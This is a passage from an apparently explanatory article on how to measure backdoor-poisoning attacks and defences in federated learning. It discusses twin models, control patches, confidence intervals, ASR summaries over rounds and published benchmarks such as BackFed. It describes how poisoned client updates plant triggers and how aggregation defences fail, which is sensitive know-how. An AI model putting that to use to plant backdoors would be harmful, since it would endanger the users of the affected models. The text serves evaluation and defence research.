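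Running the twin is also an easy way to check the test code. Dao and colleagues report that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated their published performance. If a plain white square has an ASR of 10% on a twin trained for ten classes, the tester has probably forgotten to remove the target class's images from the test set.

Subtracting the twin's ASR removes most of the error from counting target-class images. If these images make up a share $q$ of the test set and both models recognise them equally well, they add the same amount to both ASRs. The reported excess is then $(1-q)E$, where $E$ is the excess on images from the other classes. With ten equally common classes, the reported excess is 10% below $E$.

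### Triggers that work before any poisoning

Dao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds with no attacker, which gave a clean accuracy of 74.01%. Hostile clients could begin poisoning in round 2,001. One of the attacks, IBA, trains a second network to generate the trigger, using the global model as a guide. Its attack success rate reached 60% before any client had poisoned its update.

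They say this happened because the generated pattern had features of the target class and worked as a universal adversarial perturbation, a change that misleads a model on many different images. During the last 30 rounds of the attack, the attack success rate under plain averaging was 100%. If 60% is the right baseline, that is only 40 points above it.

This figure is approximate because the attacker can keep changing the trigger. The trigger with a 60% success rate was computed for an earlier model than the trigger with a 100% success rate. An exact comparison would need a twin model trained for the same number of rounds.

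The tester also has to decide which trigger to use on the twin. A trigger computed for the poisoned model might work on 30% of images when tested on the twin, while one computed for the twin might work on 60%. If the poisoned model's ASR is 100%, the excess is 70 points with the first trigger and 40 with the second. The first comparison follows the definition above and isolates the change in the model. The second measures what the attacker gained by poisoning the model instead of computing a trigger for an unpoisoned one. If the trigger is a fixed white square, the two comparisons are the same.

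Measuring the excess can change the verdict on a defence. Suppose a computed trigger works on 50% of images when every client is honest, with or without the defence. Hostile clients raise its ASR to 100% under plain averaging, but only to 60% under the defence. The defence has cut the excess from 50 points to 10, though an ASR of 60% alone would suggest that it failed, because most of that ASR was there without the attack. It is reasonable to expect a rule for combining updates to stop hostile updates from doing harm, but not to fix a weakness that honest training produces by itself.

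This may also change how one reads the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, who conclude that no robust aggregation rule reliably stops computed triggers. They tested RLR, which adjusts the server's learning rate for each parameter according to whether the clients' updates agree on its direction. Under RLR, IBA's ASR averaged 60.8% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, close to the level before poisoning. RLR may have removed nearly all of the excess, but the similarity may also be a coincidence. A model trained with RLR is a different model and needs its own twin, and the ASR did reach 100% in at least one round.

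If a trigger already works on 60% of images without poisoning, the excess ASR can't be more than 40 points, however strong the attack. A trigger that goes from 0% to 50% therefore has a larger excess than one that goes from 60% to 100%, even though the second ends up working on every image. It is best to report the success rates both with and without poisoning, so that readers can calculate the excess themselves.

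### Whether the cause matters

There is a good argument that the excess doesn't matter, because an attacker wants the model to misclassify images and has no reason to care whether poisoning or ordinary training made this possible.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call backdoor weaknesses in normally trained models "natural backdoors" and consider them as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both equally well. In one normally trained VGG16, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, under 1% of the picture, that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Existing scanners, which look for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

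This is a practical concern in federated learning because the server sends the global model to its clients. A client could compute a trigger for that model without sending a poisoned update, so the server would have nothing to detect.

The total ASR is the right figure for deciding whether a model is safe to use. If a sticker makes the model classify 93% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, the car is equally dangerous whatever the cause. The excess is the right figure for determining what the hostile clients did, comparing poisoning methods, or checking whether a defence against poisoning works.

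The two figures also need different fixes. Rejecting every hostile update would at best lower the ASR to the twin's level. To go lower, the operator has to make the model less sensitive to patterns like the trigger. Tao and colleagues report that retraining the model removed the vulnerabilities they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

### A meaningless patch

A trigger also covers part of the picture, and a model might make mistakes because the trigger hides what is underneath. To test this, the tester puts a meaningless patch, such as a block of random colours, on the same images at the same size and position as the trigger. If the trigger changes the whole image slightly, the control is random noise of the same strength.

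Covering pixels should mostly affect robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly. If the trigger hides a dog's head, the model may predict "cat", "deer" or "frog", and there is usually no reason for all of its wrong predictions to be in the attacker's target class. A 5 by 5 patch covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the hidden pixels are unlikely to explain an ASR of 80%. Sunglasses on a face cause a more serious loss of information.

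A patch can mislead an unpoisoned classifier without hiding the object. *LaVAN* (2018) computed patches that covered 2% of the pixels and no part of the main object, yet made a leading classifier of the time give wrong labels chosen by the attacker.

As a control, Brown and colleagues replaced their computed patch with a picture of a real toaster. The picture did relatively poorly, so the computed patch wasn't succeeding merely because it showed the classifier a toaster. This control is useful for a trigger that resembles the target class, but it doesn't measure the effect of covering pixels, because a toaster is meaningful to a classifier that has "toaster" as one of its labels.

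The control patch has to be in the same position as the trigger, because the same patch may do more harm over the object than over the background. A control patch in the corner would therefore be a poor match for a trigger in the middle. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) notes that most evaluations assume one fixed position, and it presents a benchmark that tests others by pasting ten patches, each in three sizes, at every second pixel position on 50,000 ImageNet images.

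The meaningless patch must also look quite different from the trigger. *UNICORN* (2023), a method for reconstructing an unknown trigger from a model, found patterns that were similar but not identical to the planted trigger and still set off the backdoor. If the trigger is a white square, a light grey square is a bad control because it may set off the backdoor too. A tester might then wrongly conclude that covering the corner of the picture causes the errors.

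The random patch should be tested on both the poisoned model and a clean one. If both give the target label, poisoning is not the explanation, but if only the poisoned model does, the backdoor responds to more than the exact trigger. Several random patches are better than one, since a single pattern could happen to resemble something the model has learned.

### Natural confusion between classes

Models also mistake one class for another without any trigger. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) measures this for attacks in which hostile clients relabel one class as another, such as airplanes as birds. It trains a federated model without an attack and counts the test images of the first class that the model assigns to the second, which it calls the baseline misclassification count. Dividing by the number of images in the first class gives a rate:

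$$\mathrm{NC}_{s \to y^{*}} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i:\,y_i = s} \mathbf{1}[G^{\text{twin}}(x_i) = y^{*}]$$

where $s$ is the source class, $n_s$ is its number of clean test images, and $y^{*}$ is the target label.

Suppose an attacker wants triggered cats labelled "dog", and the twin already labels 12% of ordinary cats "dog". If the poisoned model labels 15% of triggered cats "dog", the attack has achieved very little. An ASR of 15% for getting trucks labelled "frog" would be much stronger evidence that the attack worked, because few models confuse the two.

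For an all-to-one backdoor, the tester needs the rate at which the model gives the target label to clean images from all the other classes together. A model with the 74.01% clean accuracy reported by Dao and colleagues makes 2,599 mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Averaged over the ten possible targets, 2.9% of the images from other classes receive the target label. A trigger with no effect would therefore have an ASR of about 3%, and a defence that reached that level would have removed the trigger's whole effect.

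By the same calculation, the ten-class models in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, which were 79% accurate, would be expected to give the target label for about 2% of triggered images if they had no backdoor. The paper reports 0%. The experiment used only three target labels, so the models may simply have been unlikely to give those labels by mistake.

The controls can be arranged so that each adds one possible cause. These figures are invented, but the last two resemble the IBA result:

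| Model | Images from other classes | Labelled as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | Clean | 3% |
| Twin | With a meaningless patch | 4% |
| Twin | With the computed trigger | 60% |
| Poisoned | With the computed trigger | 100% |

Natural confusion accounts for three points, and covering pixels accounts for one. The computed pattern adds 56 points on an unpoisoned model, and poisoning adds the remaining 40.

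Edge cases and green cars have no pattern to remove, so the comparison is between the twin and the poisoned model on the same photographs. The twin can also be used to test Wang and colleagues' assumption that a model would normally classify edge cases correctly. If the twin already labels a fifth of the Southwest planes "truck", the attack did not cause those errors, and they should not count toward its success rate.

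### How many images the test needs

The test images are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different ASR. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value for about 95% of such samples. If the images are independent and the ASR is not too close to 0% or 100%, the usual approximation is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{m}}$$

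where $\hat{p}$ is the measured ASR and $m$ is the number of triggered images. With 9,000 images and an ASR of 50%, the square root is 0.0053, so the interval is about ±1 point. The interval is widest at 50%. At 95% it would be about ±0.5 points.

Smaller test sets are much less precise:

| Triggered test set | Independent images | Interval at 50% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes but the target | 9,000 | ±1.0 points |
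| CIFAR-10, one source class | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| Each patch size in the experiments of Brown and colleagues | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| Southwest planes, before rotation | 49 | ±14 points |

The formula breaks down when the trigger never works. With no successes it gives an interval of ±0, as if the tester had proved that the backdoor could never succeed. A better approach is to ask how high the true ASR could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For 300 images,

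$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The upper limit is therefore about 1%. In general it is roughly $3/m$, which statisticians call the rule of three. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, reaches 1.2%.)

A defence that "reduces the ASR to 0%" on 300 images may still leave a backdoor that works once in 200 attempts. That rate might be acceptable for a photo album but not for a door lock that allows repeated attempts.

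### Copies of the same photograph

The formulas assume that the images are independent, but altered copies of one photograph are not. If the model classifies a green car as a bird, it will probably do the same for a copy rotated by five degrees.

The green-car test described earlier used 1,000 altered versions of three photographs. If all 1,000 succeeded and were independent, the two-sided 95% lower limit for the ASR would be 99.6%. If only the three source photographs count, the limit comes from

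$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/3} \approx 0.29$$

The true ASR on green cars could then be as low as 29%. Making another 10,000 versions of the same three photographs would not reduce this uncertainty.

The right answer depends on how similar the copies' results are. If each of the source photographs has $k$ copies, the effective sample size is approximately

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

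where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same photograph. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $k$ about 333, the effective sample size is 1,000 when $\rho = 0$, about 29 when $\rho = 0.1$, and 3 when $\rho = 1$. Even a weak correlation removes nearly all of the apparent precision.

The problem is milder for the Southwest planes, where each of 49 photographs appears at four angles. With a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same photograph, the 196 images have an effective sample size of about 78, and it can't fall below 49 at any correlation.

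A tester can deal with this by calculating the ASR for each source photograph, then treating the photographs as the sample. This still assumes that the photographs represent the images of interest. Three green cars picked because they are especially green would tell us little about green cars in general, even with the wider interval.

The copies are still a good test of how reliably the backdoor works on those particular cars when the angle or framing changes. An attacker who plans to use one specific car may not need to know anything else.

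### Repeating the training

All of these intervals describe one trained model. They estimate how much its ASR might change with different test images, but not how much the results might change if someone reran the whole experiment.

In the earlier example, the defence left an ASR of 60%, compared with 50% for the twin. If each rate came from 9,000 independent images, chance in the choice of images would account for only about ±1.4 points, so the two models do differ. But two honest models trained with different seeds would also differ, and the calculation doesn't rule out a ten-point gap between them.

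Chance also affects federated training because the server picks clients at random, so the same attack could look weak in one run and strong in another. If the server selects ten of 100 clients per round, a single hostile client takes part five times in 50 rounds on average. But it takes part at most twice in about one run in nine, and at least eight times in about one in eight.

The remedy is to repeat the training with several seeds. Suppose five runs give success rates of 55%, 62%, 71%, 77% and 80%. The mean is 69% and the standard deviation $s$ is 10.4 points. For $R$ runs, the interval for the mean is

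$$\bar{p} \pm t_{R-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $t_{R-1}$ is a multiplier that allows for the small number of runs and equals 2.78 for five. The result is 69% ± 13 points. With 9,000 test images, a single run would have had an interval of about ±1 point, which looks far more precise but ignores most of the uncertainty. More images can't fix this, and neither can averaging over the last 30 rounds of one run, as Dao and colleagues do, which smooths only the variation between rounds.

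The tester should train a twin for each seed and calculate the excess separately for each pair. If a seed produces a model that is easy to mislead, both models in the pair will probably have a high ASR, so subtracting one ASR from the other removes much of the seed's effect.

A reported "±" can combine variation between target labels with variation between training runs. In their face-recognition experiments, Wenger and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation over ten target labels. With DenseNet, white tape had an ASR of 81% ± 8%, while the bandana had 98% ± 0%. The wider spread for the tape could mean that some people are harder to impersonate, or that training with this trigger is less predictable. One run per label isn't enough to tell which. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* has the same problem, because each of its three runs used a different target label. Repeating each label with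 several seeds would separate the two explanations, but it would require many more training runs.

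## Following both measures over rounds and comparing attacks and defences

A federated model changes in every round, so its clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) can change too. A single figure for either measure depends on which round is chosen or how the results from many rounds are combined, and that choice may affect which attack or defence looks better.

The invented figures below show the ASR of two attacks. The hostile clients take part in rounds 1 to 6, and only honest clients train after that.

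| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 20% | 85% | 15% | 95% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Attack B | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% | 55% | 52% | 48% |

After round 6, attack B looks six times as strong as attack A. A tester who stopped after round 5 would have concluded that A was stronger, because A scored 95% and B scored 55%.

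### Four summaries of the ASR curve

Let $a_t$ be the ASR after round $t$, and let $T$ be the last round of the attack. Four summaries are in common use:

- the final-round ASR, $a_T$
- the mean ASR over the last $k$ rounds, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} a_t$
- the peak ASR, $\max_t a_t$
- the lifespan, which is the number of rounds after $T$ for which the ASR stays above a chosen threshold

For the two attacks above, they give these results:

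| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Final attack round | 10% | 60% |
| Mean of the last three attack rounds | 40% | 55% |
| Peak | 95% | 60% |
| Lifespan with a threshold of 50% | 0 rounds | 3 rounds |

Averaging makes the result depend less on any one round, but only if the window is long compared with the swings. If the attack had ended after round 5, the three-round means would have been 65% for A and 48% for B, which reverses the ranking again.

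The right summary depends on how people use the model. If the operator releases only the finished model, the final round matters, and a mean over the last rounds gives a steadier estimate of it. If phones install every new global model, one bad round can do harm, so the peak attack success rate matters more. A hostile client receives the global model whenever the server selects that client, and can then check whether the trigger currently works.

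A single unusual round can determine the peak. The peak can also rise but never fall as the experiment gets longer, so a peak over 600 rounds is not comparable with a peak over 200.

Lifespan measures how long the backdoor keeps working after the attacker has gone, which is useful if the operator expects to find and remove hostile clients.

### BackFed's design and results

Dao and colleagues use three of these summaries in BackFed. Their CIFAR-10 experiments start from the honestly trained model described earlier. For the next 300 rounds, ten of the 100 clients are malicious, and each poisons 20 of the 64 images in every training batch whenever the server happens to select it. The attack then stops, and honest training continues for another 300 rounds.

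The paper reports the mean ASR over the last 30 attack rounds, the peak over all rounds, and the lifespan with a threshold of 50%. Under plain averaging, the results were:

| Attack | Mean, last 30 attack rounds | Peak | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Edge-case images | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 |
| Distributed pattern (DBA) | 37.8% | 46.1% | 0 |
| A3FL (computed trigger) | 96.9% | 98.2% | 299 |
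| IBA (computed trigger) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 299 |

The fixed pattern's mean was about 12 points higher than that of the edge-case images, and its lifespan was 263 rounds compared with zero. Most of this contrast in lifespan is due to the 50% threshold. The edge-case attack barely reached 50% at its best, and DBA never reached it. Even if the edge-case backdoor had stayed at 46% for all 300 honest rounds, its lifespan would still be zero.

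This matters for one of the paper's conclusions, that edge-case backdoors generally persist longer than fixed patterns. The CIFAR-10 lifespans seem to contradict it. The lifespans on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST support it, with 198 rounds for edge cases and 48 for the fixed pattern. But the edge-case attack there averaged 91.6%, so it had much further to fall before crossing the threshold.

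One alternative is to count the rounds until the ASR falls to half its value at the end of the attack. A backdoor that declined from 46% to 30% would then count as surviving. But a useless backdoor that went from 4% to 3% would too, so the ASR at the end of the attack has to appear next to the lifespan.

The two lifespans of 299 are lower limits, because the experiment ended while both backdoors still worked. They don't show which of the two computed triggers lasts longer.

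For the fixed pattern, Dao and colleagues also compared plain averaging with other rules for combining updates. Before each attack on a defended server, they ran 300 honest rounds with the defence on, so that the model could adjust to it. The table gives some of the results.

| Server's rule | Mean, last 30 attack rounds | Peak | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
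| Norm clipping (limits the size of each update) | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |
| Median of each parameter | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
| Krum (keeps the update closest to the others) | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 |
| RobustLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |

The trimmed mean defence did worse than no defence when the two were compared by the mean, but it cut the backdoor's lifespan from 263 rounds to 20.

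The server's learning rate may account for part of this. A higher rate makes a backdoor take hold sooner and fade sooner, and Dao and colleagues recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. But they set it to 0.1 for every defence that uses such a rate. If the median and the trimmed mean took full steps while plain averaging took small ones, they would show this pattern even if they resisted the backdoor no better or worse than plain averaging.

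RobustLR (RLR above) has the widest gap between mean and peak. It would probably have passed a test limited to the last few rounds, but would have looked like a complete failure if tested at the peak.

Its lifespan of 97 rounds is odd, because the ASR averaged 11.3% over 30 rounds and so can't have been above 50% in more than six of them. Against edge-case images, the same rule had a mean ASR of only 2.8%, which allows at most one such round, yet the lifespan was 133 rounds. The paper's definition of "lifespan" fits two readings. If it means an unbroken run of rounds above 50%, the ASR must have jumped just as the attack ended and then stayed high for around a hundred rounds. If it means the total number of rounds above 50%, repeated swings would explain it.

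These figures come from the first version of the paper (July 2025). Dao and colleagues presented a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026. In its abstract, they add that most of the attacks need excessive training time and computation, so a server that enforces a time limit could exclude them. An ASR measured in a simulation without a time limit does not reflect this possibility.

Clean accuracy also needs tracking over time, since a drop may be temporary. In BackFed's experiment with a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative, accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began and then recovered while the attack continued. The ASR stayed above 95%.

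### Spread between rounds

A mean is more informative with some measure of how much the rounds differ. *FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence, reports the average and the highest ASR over the last 20 of 200 rounds. In its test of MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, against an attack called LP on CIFAR-10, the average was 20.53% and the peak was 87.11%. Given these two figures, the ASR must have been at or below 50% in at least 13 of the 20 rounds, despite the peak.

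Subramanian and colleagues instead report the mean and standard deviation over the last 100 of 200 rounds. One defence they tested was FLAME, which groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. Against FLAME, the DBA attack had an ASR of 89.52% ± 2.22%, so the backdoor worked consistently. The 3DFed attack had an ASR of 85.34% ± 21.22%, with a clean accuracy of 87.55% ± 19.44%.

Given the last figure, accuracy must have been very poor in some rounds, rather than slightly below normal in all of them. For example, a run with 94% accuracy in 90 rounds and 29% in the other ten would have almost exactly this mean and standard deviation, though the true pattern may be different.

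Separate averages of clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) do not show whether the trigger worked in the rounds where clean accuracy was low. If it did, the model may simply have been broken in those rounds. If the trigger worked when clean accuracy was normal, the backdoor was more dangerous. The tester can distinguish these cases by plotting each round as a point, with clean accuracy on one axis and ASR on the other.

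Subramanian and colleagues also report the last round separately for an attack called LGA. With one hostile client among the ten in each round, their own defence had a mean ASR of 1.27% and a final-round ASR of 0.71%. With five, the mean was 8.15% and the final-round figure was 14.32%. We can't tell from these last two numbers alone whether the ASR was still rising when the experiment ended, in which case the mean understates the problem, or was fluctuating and happened to be high in the last round.

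Reporting both the mean and the peak of a run also helps readers catch mistakes, because the mean can't be higher than the peak over the same rounds. Yan and colleagues list a mean of 64.38% and a peak of 48.01% for one defence on CIFAR-100. That peak is identical to the clean accuracy for the same experiment, so it is probably a copying error. Three other peaks in the table also equal the accuracy beside them.

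Subramanian and colleagues' figures have a smaller inconsistency. They designed an attack to evade their own defence and also tested it against a rival defence, AlignIns. The abstract gives an ASR of 99.53% against AlignIns over the full 200 rounds, while the results table gives 98.70%, which should be the mean for the last 100. Even if the ASR were 100% in every earlier round, the full-run mean could not exceed 99.35%, so the two figures can't both be right as described. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that AlignIns failed.

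### Which hostile clients take part, and when

Attacks can rank differently depending on when hostile clients take part. In some experiments, the server selects these clients at random. Others include one every few rounds, all of them throughout the attack, or all of them in a single round.

Studies disagree about DBA, in which each hostile client trains with one piece of the trigger. The original DBA paper found the split trigger more effective than an ordinary one. Dao and colleagues found the reverse. On CIFAR-10, the mean attack success rate was 37.8% for DBA and 58.2% for a fixed pattern. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%.

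In the original experiments, the clients with different pieces of the trigger took part together at regular intervals, but Dao and colleagues selected clients at random. With ten hostile clients among 100 and ten places per round, at least four hostile clients appear together in only about 0.8% of rounds, or two or three rounds in 300. If the trigger has four pieces, even those rounds won't always include all of them. The model therefore usually learns the pieces at different times, and training by honest clients can weaken one piece before the model learns the next.

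When Dao and colleagues imposed conditions like those of the original paper, DBA's ASR and durability both increased. Subramanian and colleagues' results fit this. They put four hostile clients in every round and measured an ASR of about 90% for DBA, even with defences meant to stop it. Their network and other settings differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, both papers on DBA could well be right about the conditions they tested. Random selection is the more realistic condition.

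The ranking of the defences also changes. The next table compares the fixed pattern's ASR under random selection with its ASR when all the hostile clients took part in one round and enlarged their updates.

| Server's rule | Random selection over 300 rounds | One round, enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
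| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Krum fell from best to second worst, while the trimmed mean rose from worst to nearly perfect. Dao and colleagues explain that enlarged hostile updates differ greatly from honest ones but lie close to each other. Krum selects an update with near neighbours, so it tends to pick a hostile one. The trimmed mean removes large updates but misses the small differences that ordinary poisoning produces.

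The experiments differ in both the schedule and the size of the updates, so the table does not isolate the effect of the schedule. It does show that testing only one of the two attacks could make either defence look good.

Papers also rarely discuss whether hostile clients share a dataset. Dao and colleagues found that this choice affected how well Chameleon and Neurotoxin worked, both of which are methods for making backdoors last longer. Hostile clients with different data tend to change different parameters, which gives honest clients more chance of overwriting the backdoor. In most of BackFed's experiments, each hostile client has its own data.

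### Idealised and practical conditions

Chen and colleagues made such assumptions the subject of their 2026 paper. They built a test framework called TFLlib and ran six backdoor attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables. Instead of the final-round ASR, they use its mean and spread over the last 10% of training:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} a_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T}(a_t - \mu)^2}, \qquad k = 0.1\,T$$

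Here $T$ is the last round of training rather than of the attack. They report the same two quantities for clean accuracy. (The printed formula adds up $k+1$ rounds but divides by $k$, so that a constant ASR of 100% over 200 rounds would come out as 105%. The version above corrects this. The paper also calls $\sigma$ a variance, although it is a standard deviation.)

The idealised setting has IID data, equally fast clients and reliable connections. In the practical setting, the data are skewed, slower clients train for less time, and some clients lose their connection before sending an update. The paper's threat model for practical conditions also assumes that the server selects clients at random, that between 1% and 10% of them are hostile, and that hostile clients cannot enlarge their updates.

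Under idealised conditions, several attacks had an ASR near 100% on many datasets, and it changed little from round to round. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse. Several attacks still had a high ASR on CIFAR-10 and the two text datasets.

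A larger share of poisoning did not always help the attacker. On Purchase100, a table of shopping records with 100 classes, the ASR of DBA rose and fell as the share increased. At one setting the ASR was high but clean accuracy collapsed. The ASR alone would have made this look like DBA's best result, although an operator would have seen that the model no longer worked.

Chen and colleagues conclude that papers should report effectiveness, stability and the loss of clean accuracy together, because attacks can rank differently when all three are considered. The Purchase100 result supports this well.

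The preprint's evidence for the size of the gap between the two settings is weaker. The main results appear as curves without exact values, and the experiments use only plain averaging, with no defences. The two settings differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't separate the effects of skewed data, slow devices and dropped connections. The preprint is also unfinished. It leaves out incomplete results for untargeted attacks and still contains a note from one author to another.

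### Models that pass one test by failing the other

A model that has collapsed, like the one on Purchase100, can have any ASR. The next table shows some extreme cases for ten equally common classes. The first three rows follow from arithmetic, and the last two are illustrations.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the target label | 10% | 100% | 0% |
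| Always gives one other label | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Works normally, no backdoor | 85% | 2% | 84% |
| Works normally, with a backdoor | 85% | 98% | 2% |

(The 11% arises because the triggered test set has 9,000 images once the target class is gone, and 1,000 of them belong to the class that the model always names.)

Judged by ASR alone, the model that always predicts "ship" looks the safest in the table, and a defence that ruined the global model in this way would appear to have removed the backdoor completely.

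RobustLR's results in BackFed may show the opposite failure, a model that always gives the target label. On CIFAR-10, its peak ASR was exactly 100.0% for all five attacks, including DBA, which never exceeded 46.1% under plain averaging. It is hard to see why a defence would make every backdoor perfect. A simpler explanation is that the model became unstable and, in some rounds, gave nearly every image the target label. Clean accuracy in those rounds would show whether this happened, but Dao and colleagues measured their defended models' accuracy in separate runs without an attack.

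Those runs make the explanation more plausible. Models that clients trained from scratch under each rule had these clean accuracies:

| Server's rule | Clean accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% |
| Krum | 68.2% |
| Median | 54.1% |
| RobustLR | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% |

(The paper puts these figures under a heading about FEMNIST, but they probably belong to CIFAR-10. Plain averaging scores about the same as the CIFAR-10 starting model, and 10.2% is roughly what guessing would achieve with ten classes.)

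FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble each other because it assumes that hostile clients send similar ones. When no client is hostile, it can only penalise honest updates. A defence that leaves the model with chance-level accuracy has no practical value, whatever the attack success rate.

### The accuracy cost of a defence

A defence can lower clean accuracy all the time or only when somebody attacks. To distinguish the two, the tester needs four measurements, as in this invented example:

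| Server's rule | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85% | 84% |
| Defence X | 79% | 78% |
| Defence Y | 85% | 60% |

With defence X, the model loses six points whether or not there is an attack. With defence Y, it loses nothing until hostile clients take part, and then it loses 25 points. Y would therefore look better in a test without an attack, and X would look better in a test under attack. But the test under attack could not show on its own that X's loss has little to do with the attacker.

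Yan and colleagues found that, with a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, Krum had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) of any defence they tested, at 1.27%, compared with 1.55% for their own defence. But clean accuracy under attack was 44.00% with Krum, 89.98% with their defence and 85.77% with plain averaging.

Krum builds each new global model from a single client's update, so it discards nine tenths of the training in every round. When clients have skewed data, that update may also reflect an unusual mix of classes. These effects, rather than the attack, could explain much of the loss, although BackFed's Krum lost only 6.6 points in runs without an attack. The two experiments use different data splits and training schedules, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the attack's effect.

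Robust accuracy would add useful detail here. If the trigger had no effect on the Krum model, the model would classify about 44% of triggered images correctly, give about 1% the target label, and give the remaining 55% some other wrong label. The backdoor would be gone, but the model would still misclassify most triggered images. None of the four papers compared in this section measures robust accuracy.

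Yan and colleagues' own defence is four points more accurate than plain averaging under the same attack. They say their method trains the model to be more robust, which also helps on ordinary images. This is possible, but the method also gives each client extra training, which may be enough to explain the gain. Running both methods without an attack and with equal training would show how much of the gain comes from stopping the backdoor.

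### One combined score or two measures

With dozens of attacks and defences to compare, it is tempting to combine clean accuracy and ASR into one score. The simplest is the average of clean accuracy (CA) and the share of triggered images on which the attack fails:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{CA} + (1 - \mathrm{ASR})}{2}$$

This would correct the misleading ranking above. Krum would score 71% and Yan and colleagues' defence 94%. But the model that always predicts "ship" would score 55%, because it gets full marks for resisting the trigger, while plain averaging in the same experiment would score only 44%.

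A harmonic mean is stricter, because it is low whenever either part is low:

$$H = \frac{2\,\mathrm{CA}\,(1 - \mathrm{ASR})}{\mathrm{CA} + (1 - \mathrm{ASR})}$$

The "ship" model now scores 18% and plain averaging 4%, so neither looks acceptable. But $H$ can still give very different models the same score. A model with 60% clean accuracy and no working backdoor scores 75%, as does one with 90% clean accuracy and a backdoor that works on 36% of triggered images. The second is clearly better for sorting holiday photographs, but a trigger that works a third of the time is unacceptable in a system that decides who may enter a building.

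Any formula that combines the two measures into one score weights ordinary mistakes against successful attacks, and the right weighting depends on the application. A low score could also mean either that the model has a backdoor or that it has stopped working, and these problems need different remedies.

A combined score is still useful for an automated search through thousands of settings, as long as the researcher publishes the formula and the two measures it combines. For comparing finished defences, it is usually better to first set a limit on the acceptable loss of clean accuracy, such as two points below plain averaging without an attack, and then rank the defences that meet it by ASR. Readers who prefer a different limit can redo the ranking if they have both numbers for each defence.

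If one defence has both higher clean accuracy and a lower ASR than another, it is better however the two measures are weighted. Yan and colleagues' defence beat FLIP on both measures in the same test, where FLIP scored 85.95% and 4.37%. The comparison with Krum technically involves a trade-off, because Krum's ASR was 0.28 points lower, but its clean accuracy was also 46 points lower, and few operators would accept that loss for such a small reduction in ASR.

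## What can be measured without knowing the trigger

The attack success rate (ASR) is easy to measure in a laboratory, where the same researcher is both attacker and tester. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) point out in *BaFFLe* that defenders can't measure it, because only the attacker knows which inputs trigger the backdoor.

### What the server can see

A server that runs a real federation may not have suitable test images either. Dao and colleagues assume it has no clean data, because requiring such data would conflict with the privacy that federated learning promises. Khan and colleagues list three defences, including FLTrust, that do require the server to hold a small clean dataset.

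The server may not see the individual updates. An update can leak information about the data used to compute it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the combined update. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations*, note that the protocol requires extra communication, and *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) calls it widely adopted.

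Suppose three clients change a parameter by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In another round, the changes are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.8. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, which is 0.6 in both rounds, so it can't detect the 0.8.

Several methods can partly replace the triggered test set:

| Method | What it needs | What it outputs | Works with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking clean accuracy | Clean labelled images | A percentage | Yes |
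| BaFFLe | Clients that test the model on their own data | A decision to keep or discard the new global model | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse | The global model and some clean images | A suspected target label and a likely trigger | Yes |
| BackdoorIndicator | Unrelated images and every client's model | Suspected clients and a target label | No |
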